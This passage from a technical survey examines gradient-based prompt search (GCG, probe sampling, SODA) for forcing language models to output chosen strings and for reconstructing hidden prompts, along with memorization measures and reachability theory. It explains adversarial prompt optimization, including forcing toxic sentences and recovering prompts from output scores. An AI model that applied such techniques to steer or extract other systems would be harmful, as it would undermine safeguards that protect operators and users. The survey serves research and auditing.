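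Stopping at the first success saves a lot of compute when the task is easy. Given the model's full next-token scores, SODA recovered every two-token prompt and about 90% of four-token prompts within 1,000 iterations, which is 1% of the 100,000-iteration limit. But it recovered only 13.6% of ten-token prompts within the limit, so at least 86% of those searches ran to the end. On hard tasks, failed searches use most of the compute. Checking for success takes about a quarter of SODA's operations, while GCG needs no extra operations for this because it uses the tests it already runs.

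Restarts multiply the compute a search uses, though running them in parallel can save time. Skapars and colleagues ran 100 searches in parallel to recover natural prompts of up to 17 tokens. SODA makes no random choices in its first 1,500 steps, so a restart needs different starting scores as well as a new random seed.

Reconstructing a prompt also takes more compute when its length is unknown. To cover every length from one to ten tokens, an investigator needs ten searches, and those with the wrong length will usually run to the iteration limit. In a test with prompts of up to five tokens, SODA never accepted a prompt of the wrong length in 10,000 iterations. An auditor who only wants to force a target output doesn't need the original length and can pick one that is long enough. However, Schwarzschild and colleagues' search for the shortest prompt also requires repeated runs at different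 lengths.

Choosing the settings can take more compute than the search itself. Shin and colleagues spent two days on eight GPUs testing AutoPrompt settings for one sentiment task. Skapars and colleagues tuned each method separately for each model, usually with 1,000 iterations on each of 1,000 practice prompts. At 12 seconds per prompt, testing one SODA setting on TinyStories-33M would take more than three hours.

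### Probe sampling

Since GCG spends almost all its computation on testing candidates, the obvious way to save is to run fewer tests on the large model. Zhao and colleagues do this with probe sampling, in which a much smaller draft model first filters the candidates. With *B* candidates, each step works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of all *B* candidates on the draft model.
2. Compute the loss of a small random sample, the probe set, on the large model.
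3. Compare how the two models rank the probe set, which gives an agreement score α between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the (1 − α)*B*/*R* candidates with the lowest draft loss, and test them on the large model.
5. Choose the best candidate that the large model has tested, including those in the probe set.

The user sets *R*, which controls how strict the filter is. When the models agree more, the search relies more on the draft model and keeps fewer candidates. Zhao and colleagues chose *R* = 8 and a probe set of *B*/16. With 512 candidates and GPT-2 as the draft model, α averaged 0.45, so the large model tested 32 candidates in the probe set and about 35 afterwards. In the 7-billion-parameter example, this reduces each step to about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations, including the draft model's work. The budget of 10¹⁷ operations then allows about 3,600 steps instead of 555.

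The measured gains were smaller. Steps ran 3.5 to 4.1 times as fast on Llama 2 and 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast on Vicuna, with about the same memory use. Adding simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse prompt, raised the largest speed-up to 6.3 times. AutoPrompt ran 1.8 times as fast on two classification tasks and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. AutoPrompt may have gained less because its draft model was about a third the size of the main model, so using it saved less compute.

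A faster step doesn't help if the search chooses worse replacements. Zhao and colleagues checked for this using a looser measure of success than an exact match, so their success rates don't apply directly to forcing a target string.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 66% |
| Probe sampling, recommended settings with GPT-2 | 85% |
| Stricter filter (*R* = 64) | 60% |
| Probe set of only eight candidates | 64% |
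| Flan-T5 as the draft model | 57% |
| Sheared-LLaMA as the draft model | 91% |

The method fails when the filter leaves too few candidates, when the probe set is too small to measure agreement, or when the draft model is a poor match. The best draft model was Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, the model being searched. Yet it had the lowest average agreement score of the draft models, at 0.35, while Flan-T5 had the highest, at 0.61. This suggests that the score is a poor guide to which draft model to use, although a high score may also have hurt Flan-T5's results by making the search keep fewer candidates.

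The score's formula raises another doubt. For a probe set of *k* candidates, where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two models' ranks for candidate *i*, the paper gives

α = 1 − 3 Σᵢ *d*ᵢ² / (*k*(*k*² − 1)).

The standard formula for Spearman's rank correlation has a 6 where the paper's formula has a 3. With a 3, two unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average, so GPT-2's 0.45 would mean its ranking was no better than chance. The paper's pseudocode uses the Spearman correlation itself, under which 0.45 is moderate agreement.

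If the printed formula produced the reported scores, much of the speed-up may come from testing fewer candidates. In one test on Llama 2, simulated annealing without a draft model cut the operations per step from 198 trillion to 40 trillion, while the success rate fell only from 57% to 55%. But the large differences between draft models suggest that the filter does affect the search. Running GCG with 67 randomly chosen candidates per step would show how much the draft model adds.

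Probe sampling is also less useful for some of the searches in this report. When the target model is as small as TinyStories-33M, it is hard to use a much smaller draft model. Skapars and colleagues left probe sampling out of their reconstruction tests because they didn't expect it to carry over to that task. When the goal is to match one model's exact next-token scores, a different model's ranking of the candidates may be a poor guide.

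## How target length and prompt length affect success

Longer targets are much harder to force, and longer prompts make forcing easier. Cherepanova and Zou measured both effects in 2024. They ran GCG on 800 target sentences, 200 from each of four collections, using four chat models from 2023. Each search had a 20-token prompt and 1,000 iterations. A run succeeded if the greedy output contained the target, even with other text around it. The table gives success rates in percent.

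| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News titles | Work emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| Llama-2-13B | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

Target length made an even bigger difference. For targets of up to ten tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it was below 20% on Vicuna-7B and below 10% on Llama-2-7B.

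The true rates may be slightly lower. The paper's appendix lists 17 prompts as successful, but two of the outputs don't contain the target. For the target "Let me know if you have questions", for example, the model wrote "Let me know if you have any questions".

Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised Llama-2-7B's success rate from 40% to 67% on Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% on news titles. With 200 targets in each collection, gains this large are very unlikely to be chance. The extra positions probably help by giving the search more ways to improve the prompt. With 256 shortlisted tokens per position, ten more positions add 2,560 possible replacements at every step, and the search can use any that lowers the loss. The longer prompt also takes about 30% more compute per iteration for a 15-token target, but this probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

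### Does the prompt only influence the first tokens?

Cherepanova and Zou suggest that long targets are hard because a model predicts each token from all the text before it, so a gibberish prompt would mainly influence the first few output tokens and have less effect as the output grows.

Success falls faster with target length than it would if each token independently had the same chance of coming out right. If short targets average seven tokens and long ones 25, that model would turn Vicuna's 91% success on short targets into about 71% on long ones, and Llama 2's 71% into about 29%, but the measured rates were far lower.

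The failed outputs give mixed evidence for this explanation. One target was "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza." Vicuna reproduced it through "Russian" but then named a post-hardcore band, as the explanation predicts. The paper's other three examples of failures were wrong from the start, including one for the very short target "Hunter, Per your request." Four examples are too few to settle the matter. Recording the position of the first wrong token in every failed output would test the explanation directly, but Cherepanova and Zou don't report this.

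Experiments with soft prompts show that a single prompt position can influence tokens more than a thousand positions into the output. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimized a single free vector until Llama-3.1-8B predicted at least 99% of the tokens in a 1,568-token book passage. They used teacher forcing, which can hide an early error that would derail greedy decoding. Even so, the model correctly predicted an average of about 1,094 more tokens with such a vector than without one.

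Twenty real tokens may not be able to do the same, because a free vector can take vastly more values than a token can. Tarasov and colleagues, who ran similar experiments, suspect that such a vector works by "brittle steering", for example by capturing the model's attention, and doesn't store the text in a form the model could use for anything else.

A theoretical result comes closer to supporting the original explanation. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that if a model can't do a long task without a prompt, a much shorter prompt will, with high probability, not help enough. Their reason is that a short prompt has a limited effect on the later part of the output. Their setting is somewhat different because the prompt comes before a set of questions and has to produce the right answer to each.

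Yu and colleagues advise keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's. They warn that with a very long prompt the model may give the same answer whatever the question, though this isn't a problem when the goal is to force a single fixed string.

### Targets that surprise the model

Cherepanova and Zou also expected targets that the model finds improbable to be harder to force. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher for text the model finds less predictable. The two collections with the lowest average perplexity, Wikipedia and the toxic sentences, had the highest success rates, but there were only four collections, and they differ in other ways. They found no clear trend among individual targets. But GCG succeeded less than 3% of the time on random strings of tokens, which are about as unpredictable as text can be.

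Kuratov and colleagues found that their vector was limited by the text's total loss without any prompt. This total depends on both length and perplexity, since it is the number of tokens times the average loss per token. The table shows, for two models, the longest text the vector could encode and how much the vector reduced the text's total loss.

| Model and text | Longest text (tokens) | Average reduction in loss (bits) |
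|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, book passages | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 792 | 4,541 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, book passages | 512 | 2,120 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, random words | 316 | 2,265 |

On the larger model, the vector could encode about twice as many tokens of ordinary prose as of random words, but it reduced the loss by nearly the same amount for both. Prose is easier to encode because the model can predict much of it without the vector. The two reductions differed more on the older Pythia models.

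If hard prompts work in a similar way, total loss would explain several of the GCG results. Cherepanova and Zou's Harry Potter sentences, from a separate test, had an average loss of about 3.2 nats per token on Llama-2-7B, assuming their perplexity figures are logarithms. A 22-token sentence at that rate has a total loss of about 70 nats. No model can average a loss below log 32,000, or 10.4 nats, on tokens drawn at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. Ten random tokens therefore have a total loss of at least 104 nats on average, so they should be harder to force than the 22-token sentence.

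Target length might also explain why individual targets showed no clear trend between perplexity and success. Perplexity is based on the average loss per token, so a short, odd email can have a higher perplexity than a long encyclopedia sentence but a lower total loss. Comparing success with total loss would be a better test.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, varied both target length and prompt length. They optimized soft prompts of one to five vectors for 20 targets at each combination of lengths, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the target exactly. For a given number of vectors, success stayed high up to a certain target length and then dropped sharply. The target length at which half the searches succeeded grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a straight line fitted this relationship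 with an R² of 0.999 for book text and 0.995 for random strings. Searches reached longer targets for book text than for random strings.

This agrees with the gain from 20 to 30 tokens in the GCG experiments, but Meyer and colleagues used soft prompts because they considered a direct search over real tokens intractable. With real tokens, the threshold may be less sharp, because GCG often misses prompts that exist. There are also far fewer short prompts than long strings, so short prompts can't force every long string.

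### The adversarial compression ratio

If prompt length matters so much, the shortest prompt that forces a text says something about how much of the text the model already knows. Schwarzschild and colleagues turn this into a measure of memorization, the adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = tokens in the target / tokens in the shortest prompt that forces it.

A passage counts as memorized under this test if its ratio is above 1, meaning that a prompt shorter than the passage makes the model output it. A four-token prompt produces "To be or not to be, that is the question", which has 12 tokens, so the passage's ratio is at least 3.

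Their search, MiniPrompt, restarts GCG at different prompt lengths. Suppose the target has 20 tokens. MiniPrompt starts with five prompt tokens and fails, so it adds five more and raises the iteration limit by 20%, from 200 to 240. It succeeds with ten tokens, so it tries nine, which also works, and then eight, which fails. It would normally add five tokens after a failure, for a total of 13, but nine have already worked, so the search stops. The reported ratio is 20/9, or about 2.2.

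Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the measure on several kinds of text, mainly with Pythia-1.4B:

- For 100 famous quotes, the average ratio was 1.17, and 47% had a ratio above 1.
- When ChatGPT paraphrased the same quotes, the average fell to 0.68 and the share above 1 to 11%.
- For sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the model's training, the search never found a prompt shorter than the target.
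- It never found one for 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens either.
- Wikipedia sentences from the training data fell between the quotes and the news. Those that counted as memorized tended to follow wording that appears many times online, such as "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana."

Larger Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters, compressed more of the quotes.

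Longer targets could reach higher ratios of target length to prompt length, although long targets were the hardest ones in Cherepanova and Zou's experiments. These findings are compatible because once a model has started a quote it has memorized, it can continue without relying on the prompt, so extra target tokens add little to the total loss. The prompt only has to get the quote started, and a longer quote therefore gives a higher ratio. With an unfamiliar sentence, the prompt has to raise the probability of many more of the tokens.

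The threshold of 1 is a choice. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried requiring a text's ratio to exceed the one achieved by SMAZ, an ordinary compression program for short texts, and far fewer texts counted as memorized.

### Models trained to forget

A model that no longer completes a passage may still have it memorized. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model completed none of those answers exactly. Prompts found by MiniPrompt, each shorter than its target answer, still made the model output a considerable share of them.

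They found a similar result with a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Nearly as many Harry Potter texts had a ratio above 1 after this training as before.

Cherepanova and Zou saw a larger change with 20-token prompts. GCG forced 66% of 60 sentences about Harry Potter from the original Llama-2-7B, but only 36% from the version trained to forget. The two results are compatible because a text can get harder to force with 20 tokens without its ratio falling below 1. The sentences' average loss had also risen from about 3.2 to 4.3 nats per token, so one would expect a lower success rate.

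The 60 sentences are a poor test of what the model remembers from the books, because several of them are wrong. One target is "Hermione's cat is a white cat named Snowy", but in the books the cat is ginger and called Crookshanks. Making the model output that sentence shows only that the search works.

### How far to trust the ratio

MiniPrompt finds a short prompt, but not necessarily the shortest, so a weak search overstates the shortest length and understates the ratio. In the 20-token example, the search ended after one failed run with eight tokens, so it would have missed a six-token prompt if one existed. If each run has an 80% chance of finding a prompt when there is one, the search has only a 41% chance of getting from ten tokens down to six, because that takes four successes in a row.

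Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that they find only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt. Their check with random search makes it less likely that gradient search happened to work better on the quotes, but two weak searches could still miss the same short prompts. The results for news and random strings therefore show only that the search found no shorter prompt; shorter ones may exist.

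Better algorithms would narrow the gap, but probably can't close it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt within a length limit forces a given string under greedy decoding is NP-complete. No known method answers that question quickly for every model and string, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof covers the worst case, so ordinary models and targets may be easier.

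A ratio of target length to prompt length above 1 can't be explained by a weak search, but it doesn't prove memorization either. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the method on Llama 2 13B with two sports quotes. They found a 14-token prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, a ratio of 1.05. The model can't have memorized Brunson's remark, because he made it during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training.

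The Brunson prompt contains many of the target's words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". The compression ratio allows this, and even the four-token prompt for the Shakespeare line includes "TOBE". Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each reused token. If the penalty were one full token, a single reused token would lower the Brunson prompt's ratio to 1.

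Their test of success was also looser than an exact match. It required a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per target token, which for 23 tokens guarantees a string probability of only 9%, so greedy decoding could still produce a wrong token. They loosened the test because the original code checks each token under teacher forcing and stops at the first match, which often holds by a tiny margin. In 11 of their 16 runs, the code reported a success, but greedy decoding did not produce the target. They don't know whether this affected the published results.

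The Brunson example is a single case, and the search found a prompt only slightly shorter than the target. But it suggests that a fixed threshold of 1 will become less reliable as models improve. A better model predicts more of any ordinary sentence unaided, so a shorter prompt is enough, whether or not the sentence was in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues propose comparing each passage with similar passages that the model can't have seen. If there are *N* of these controls, they calculate

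*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1).

If two of 99 controls had a ratio at least as high as the Gretzky quote's, *p* would be 0.03. That would be fairly good evidence of memorization, provided the controls are comparable. With Brunson's remark as the only control, *p* can't be lower than 0.5, so this pair alone can't show that the model memorized Gretzky's line.

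The paraphrased quotes could serve as rough controls for the earlier experiment, though they may keep some of the original wording. Of the paraphrases, 11% had a ratio above 1, compared with 47% of the originals, so memorization probably explains much of the difference but not every ratio above 1.

Short targets are the easiest to force, but forcing one is the weakest evidence of memorization, so experiments with them most need controls. In a test with ordinary prompts, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked the next ten tokens. The model reproduced 7.5% of the continuations from its training data and about 1.8% of those from newer articles, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary prediction.

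### Why longer prompts are harder to reconstruct

Extra prompt tokens help with forcing because any prompt that produces the target counts as a success. In reconstruction, however, the search must recover each extra token exactly. The table shows the percentage of random prompts of each length that Skapars and colleagues' algorithm SODA recovered. As in the earlier comparison of methods, the search received full scores for one output position and could run for 100,000 steps.

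| Prompt tokens | TinyStories-33M | Smallest GPT-2 | GPT-2, 1.5B | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 93.7 | 92.2 | 67.4 | 42.4 |
| 7 | 86.7 | 29.4 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 12.9 | 10.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

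Success falls quickly as prompts get longer, but much more slowly than the number of possible prompts grows. On TinyStories-33M, lengthening the prompt from seven tokens to eight multiplies the possibilities by 50,257, while the success rate drops from 86.7% to 66.0%. The search uses gradients to rule out most of the possibilities without testing them. For two-token prompts, 100,000 random guesses would cover 0.004% of the possibilities, but SODA found every two-token prompt it was tested on within 1,000 steps.

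The failures on longer prompts probably come from the search, because the full scores seem to be enough to identify the original prompt. SODA never accepted a wrong prompt in Skapars and colleagues' tests when it had those scores. Some long prompts took thousands of steps before the search made visible progress, so more steps might recover more of them. Tokens in the middle of the prompt were the hardest to recover. The last token was easier, probably because it has the most direct effect on the next-token scores. The first token was also easier, but the team doesn't know why.

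Longer prompts can be recovered when they are written in ordinary language. SODA, running 100 searches in parallel, recovered the 16-token prompt "Rover showed her how to turn the tap on, and water came splashing" from the model's scores. The longest examples had 17 tokens and came from children's stories like those the model had trained on, while the longest from Reddit had 13. These examples were selected from the successes, so they don't show how often such long prompts can be recovered.

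A longer target is harder to force, but it usually gives a reconstruction search more evidence about the original prompt. The model's scores provide further evidence. The table shows the percentage of one- to three-token prompts that SODA recovered in Skapars and colleagues' tests, by the number of output tokens it received and the number of the model's highest scores supplied with each token.

| Scores given per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
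|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Highest score | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| Ten highest | 34.7 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

Even one score per token helps a lot when the output is long, because 100 exact numbers narrow down the prompt far more than 100 words do. With all the scores at each position, a longer output slightly lowers the recovery rate. The scores at one position already identify the prompt, so the other 99 positions add little information, take more compute, and may make the search harder.

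## Which strings a prompt can and cannot reach

A string is reachable at a given prompt length if at least one prompt of that length makes the model output it exactly under greedy decoding. A search can fail because the target is unreachable at the allowed length, or because the search missed a prompt that works. More steps or a better algorithm can help only in the second case.

### Counting prompts and targets

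Under greedy decoding each prompt has one output, so there can't be more reachable targets than prompts. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*ᵏ prompts of *k* tokens and *V*ᵐ targets of *m* tokens. If *k* is less than *m*, the share of targets that are reachable is at most

*V*ᵏ / *V*ᵐ = *V*^(*k* − *m*).

For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of *V* = 50,257 tokens, eight-token prompts can reach at most 1/50,257² of all ten-token targets, or about 4 in 10 billion. Allowing shorter prompts barely changes this, because there are 50,257 times as many eight-token prompts as seven-token ones. The limit doesn't depend on the model's size or training.

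Schwarzschild and colleagues searched for prompts shorter than their target strings and found none for 100 random strings. At most about one random string in 50,000 has such a prompt, so even a perfect search would almost certainly have found none.

When *k* is at least *m*, there are at least as many prompts as targets, but some targets may still have no prompt. If *k* equaled *m* and each prompt's output were drawn at random from all the targets, some targets would have several prompts and about 37% would have none. With one more prompt token, each target would have 50,257 prompts on average, and almost every target would have at least one. Real outputs are much less evenly spread, because a model continues many different prompts with the same predictable text. The searches in *Claudini* used 15-token prompts for random ten-token targets, so they could have failed either because no prompt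 existed or because they didn't find one that did.

### Why ordinary text often escapes the limit

Ordinary text is a tiny part of all possible strings. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Suppose a model's average loss on ordinary text is 3.2 nats per token, roughly the figure for Cherepanova and Zou's Harry Potter sentences. Then only about e³², or 8 × 10¹³, ten-token strings are typical of such text. There are 4 × 10³⁷ eight-token prompts, more than enough for each of these strings to have its own prompt, although counting can't prove that each does.

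A longer prompt can contain the target and ask the model to repeat it. This takes only a few more tokens than the target, so the counting limit doesn't apply. But repetition can fail, as it does with the glitch tokens that Wu and colleagues searched for.

Long strings can also be hard to reach. Meyer and colleagues fine-tuned models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and dropped abruptly beyond a length that varied by model. The team takes this as support for its theory that every transformer has a limit on what it can output, however long the prompt. The evidence is fairly weak, because the models had never trained on longer strings, and a different prompt might have worked where the copying prompt failed.

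### Limits inside the model

Counting shows that most long strings are out of reach of short prompts, but not which ones. The model's last step can rule out particular tokens. It typically gives each token *v* a score *f*ᵥ · *h*, where *h* is the model's final internal vector and *f*ᵥ is a fixed vector for that token. Suppose the vector for token C lies exactly halfway between those for tokens A and B. Then

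score of C = ½ (score of A) + ½ (score of B),

whatever *h* is. C can never score higher than both A and B, so, barring ties, no prompt of any length can force a string that contains it. The same is true of any token whose vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) mentions a related problem, the softmax bottleneck, which can leave a language model unable to predict some tokens. Someone with the weights can check for tokens like C by linear programming, without searching for prompts.

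Meyer and colleagues extend the counting argument to soft prompts. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a free vector can take only finitely many distinguishable values. If each of its *d* numbers lies between −*r* and *r*, and differences smaller than ε don't affect the model's output, then *k* vectors can produce at most (1 + 2*r*/ε)^(*dk*) different outputs. The target length at which some strings become unreachable therefore grows at most in proportion to *k*. The simplest version of the formula gave a maximum target length per vector that was 8 to 20 times what the team's searches reached. More realistic assumptions about the embedding space reduced this to between 5 and 11 times.

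An unreachable string can still appear when a model samples its tokens at random. Meyer and colleagues note only that the string's probability can't exceed 50%, because greedy decoding would produce any string more likely than that.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove what looks like the opposite result, that a GPT-style transformer can almost always produce any output from some input. Each layer in such a model normalizes its input *x*, computes something from it, and adds the result back to *x*:

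*g*(*x*) = *f*(LN(*x*)) + *x*.

The normalized input has a limited size, so *f* can move *x* only a limited distance. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that, for any desired output *y*, some *x* satisfies *x* = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). The same holds for a stack of such layers. In a demonstration, GPT-2's last layer decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which could not have been in its training data.

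The two results are compatible. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem allows input vectors of any size and unlimited precision, and it covers all positions at once, with no generated tokens fed back in. A forcing prompt, however, must consist of vocabulary tokens, and the model has to generate the target one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorems don't directly apply to that case.

### Reachable sets and k-ε controllability

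Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, describe prompting using control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. They place a prompt *u* before a fixed text *x*₀. The reachable output set *R*(*x*₀) contains every string that some prompt makes the model output immediately after *x*₀. The subset *R*ᵏ(*x*₀) contains the strings reachable with prompts of at most *k* tokens. If *x*₀ is empty, reaching a string is the same as forcing the model to output it.

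A model is fully controllable if every string is reachable from every fixed text. Nobody can test that, so Bhargava and colleagues define a weaker property for a dataset of pairs (*x*₀, *y*), each made of a fixed text and a target. The model is *k*-ε controllable on the dataset if

Pr[ *y* is not in *R*ᵏ(*x*₀) ] ≤ ε.

If ten-token prompts can reach 97% of the targets in a dataset, the model is 10-0.03 controllable on that dataset. For the same model, ε, the fraction of targets the prompts can't reach, could be close to 1 on a dataset of long random strings.

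Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, define controllability differently. They consider only "meaningful" sentences, meaning those that can be assembled from pieces of text found on the internet. A model is controllable if, for each such sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it with probability close to 1. This definition restricts the targets much more than Bhargava and colleagues do, but its test of success is stricter, because greedy decoding can produce a long target exactly even when the target's total probability is almost zero.

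Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable, but they come close to assuming it by postulating that every meaningful sentence has a meaningful input that leads to it. Their formal condition for control in a conversation is also demanding. Applied to tokens under greedy decoding, it would require that no two tokens at one position lead to the same next token, whereas real models often predict "the" after many different words. In that part of the paper, the user also writes every other token of the text to be controlled, while Bhargava and colleagues require the model to generate the whole target.

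Soatto and colleagues also say that their account can't predict what a model will do when given gibberish. That limits its use here, since gradient searches often find gibberish prompts.

### A theorem about one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At each position, the layer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, so part of the output comes from the fixed text and part from the prompt. Suppose we want a particular output vector at position *i* of the fixed text. Without a prompt, the layer's output there may have a component at right angles to that vector, of length *P*ᵢ. The prompt has to cancel this component, and each prompt token can contribute only so much. No prompt of *k* tokens can succeed if, at any position,

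*P*ᵢ > *k*γᵢ, where γᵢ = e^α σᵥ*M* / *g*ᵢ.

*M* is the maximum allowed length of a prompt token's vector, and σᵥ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch that vector when computing its contribution. *g*ᵢ is the total attention weight of the fixed text before normalization, and e^α is an upper limit on the unnormalized weight of one prompt token.

As an invented example, let *g*ᵢ = 20, e^α = 2.7 and σᵥ*M* = 1, so γᵢ is 0.135. If *P*ᵢ is 0.5, no three-token prompt can work, because the threshold is 3 × 0.135, or about 0.41. With four tokens the threshold rises to 0.54, so the theorem no longer rules the output out, but it doesn't show that the output is reachable. According to the formula, a larger *g*ᵢ lowers the threshold and rules out more outputs, whereas the paper's appendix suggests that a larger *g*ᵢ may make outputs easier to reach.

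The theorem can't show that a complete model is unable to output a given string. It covers only one layer, and Bhargava and colleagues don't resolve the case of many layers. It also concerns one exact vector, while forcing a token only requires that token to score highest, which many vectors can achieve. The limit α is calculated for the worst possible alignment between the prompt and the fixed text, so it can be far too high. If α were 20, e^α would be about 485 million, and the theorem would rule out almost no outputs.

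Jiang and Haghtalab also find that attention alone cannot produce some outputs. In their setting, where every input vector can be chosen freely, that limit disappears once the layer normalizes its input and adds it back to the output.

### Experiments on single tokens

Bhargava and colleagues then measured how often short prompts could force one chosen token after a Wikipedia passage, which in their main test was 8 to 32 tokens long. The search first built prompts of one to three tokens backwards, testing every vocabulary token in front of the prompt so far and keeping the best. If that failed, it ran GCG with four, six, eight and then ten tokens. The table shows the percentage of targets reached with at most ten prompt tokens on three models from 2023.

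| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual next token in the passage | 97.2 | 98.6 | 97.0 |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | 89.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| A random vocabulary token | 46.4 | not tested | not tested |

Many of the tokens in the first row were probably already the model's most likely output without an added prompt, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The random tokens are a harder test. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four or fewer prompt tokens, and a token's original rank was a poor predictor of how long a prompt it needed.

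The paper describes the other random tokens as unreachable, but also notes that these searches give only a lower bound on the reachable set. Each GCG run tested about 26,000 candidates, a tenth as many as a full run in Cherepanova and Zou's experiments. There are also vastly more ten-token prompts than single-token targets, so counting gives no reason to expect that any token is unreachable. The true share of reachable tokens could be anywhere from 46% to 100%.

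When the target was the actual next token, the failure rate fell roughly exponentially as the allowed prompt length grew. Bhargava and colleagues don't know whether this trend continues for prompts longer than ten tokens.

### What a failed search shows

The backward search tests the whole vocabulary for its first token, so a failure at that stage proves that no one-token prompt works. For longer prompts, researchers can at best estimate the probability that one works. Jones and colleagues don't need this estimate for their normalized success rate because they count only targets that some method reached.

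Skapars and colleagues propose using a search's past success rate to interpret its failures. When SODA had the model's full next-token scores, it found about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 iterations. If the search fails on a new output after 1,000 iterations, they conclude with 90% confidence that any prompt behind that output was not four tokens long.

This confuses two probabilities. The 90% is the chance that the search succeeds if a four-token prompt exists. The chance that such a prompt exists after the search has failed also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If that prior probability is *q* and the success rate is *s*, Bayes' rule gives

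chance that a prompt exists after a failure = *q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *q*].

If an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a four-token prompt produced the output, one failed search with a success rate of 90% lowers that chance to 9%, which is close to what Skapars and colleagues claim. But if the investigator has good reason to start at 90%, the same failure lowers it only to 47%.

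The success rate must also come from similar cases. The table applies the formula to several of SODA's measured success rates, always with a 50% prior.

| Search | Success rate | Chance that a prompt exists after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M, four-token prompts, full scores, 1,000 iterations | 90% | 9% |
| The same, 100,000 iterations | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, four-token prompts, full scores, 100,000 iterations | 74.1% | 21% |
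| Qwen-2.5-3B, eight-token prompts, full scores, 100,000 iterations | 0.4% | 50% |
| TinyStories-33M, prompts of up to three tokens, 100 tokens of text, 1,000 iterations | 16.7% | 45% |

A failed search is strong evidence that no prompt of that length can produce the string if the investigator can see the model's full scores, the prompt is short and the model is small, but it is almost no evidence for eight-token prompts on Qwen or when the investigator can see only the output text.

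Even a success rate measured on the right model and length may be too optimistic for an auditor. Skapars and colleagues generated their test outputs from random prompts, so outputs that many prompts produce appeared often. The string an auditor chooses may be one that only a few prompts produce, and those prompts are probably harder to find. Repeating a failed search doesn't necessarily help either, because SODA's early steps involve no randomness and a second run of 1,000 iterations would fail the same way.

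Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, offer a guarantee based on random sampling. They divide the possible outputs into *N* categories, such as levels of formality, and draw prompts at random from a fixed distribution. A category that comes up with probability at least *p* is missing from *n* samples with probability at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a chance of at least 1 − δ of seeing every such category, it is enough to draw

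*n* ≥ max( *N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*) ) samples.

With ten categories, *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 528 samples. If a category never appears, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts from that distribution lead to it.

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes an estimate from sampled prompts for Gemma3-4B, in which most of a formality scale was still out of reach after five turns of conversation. The paper calls that region provably unreachable, but the sampling guarantee supports only the claim that prompts like the sampled ones rarely lead there, which is weaker than saying that no prompt does.

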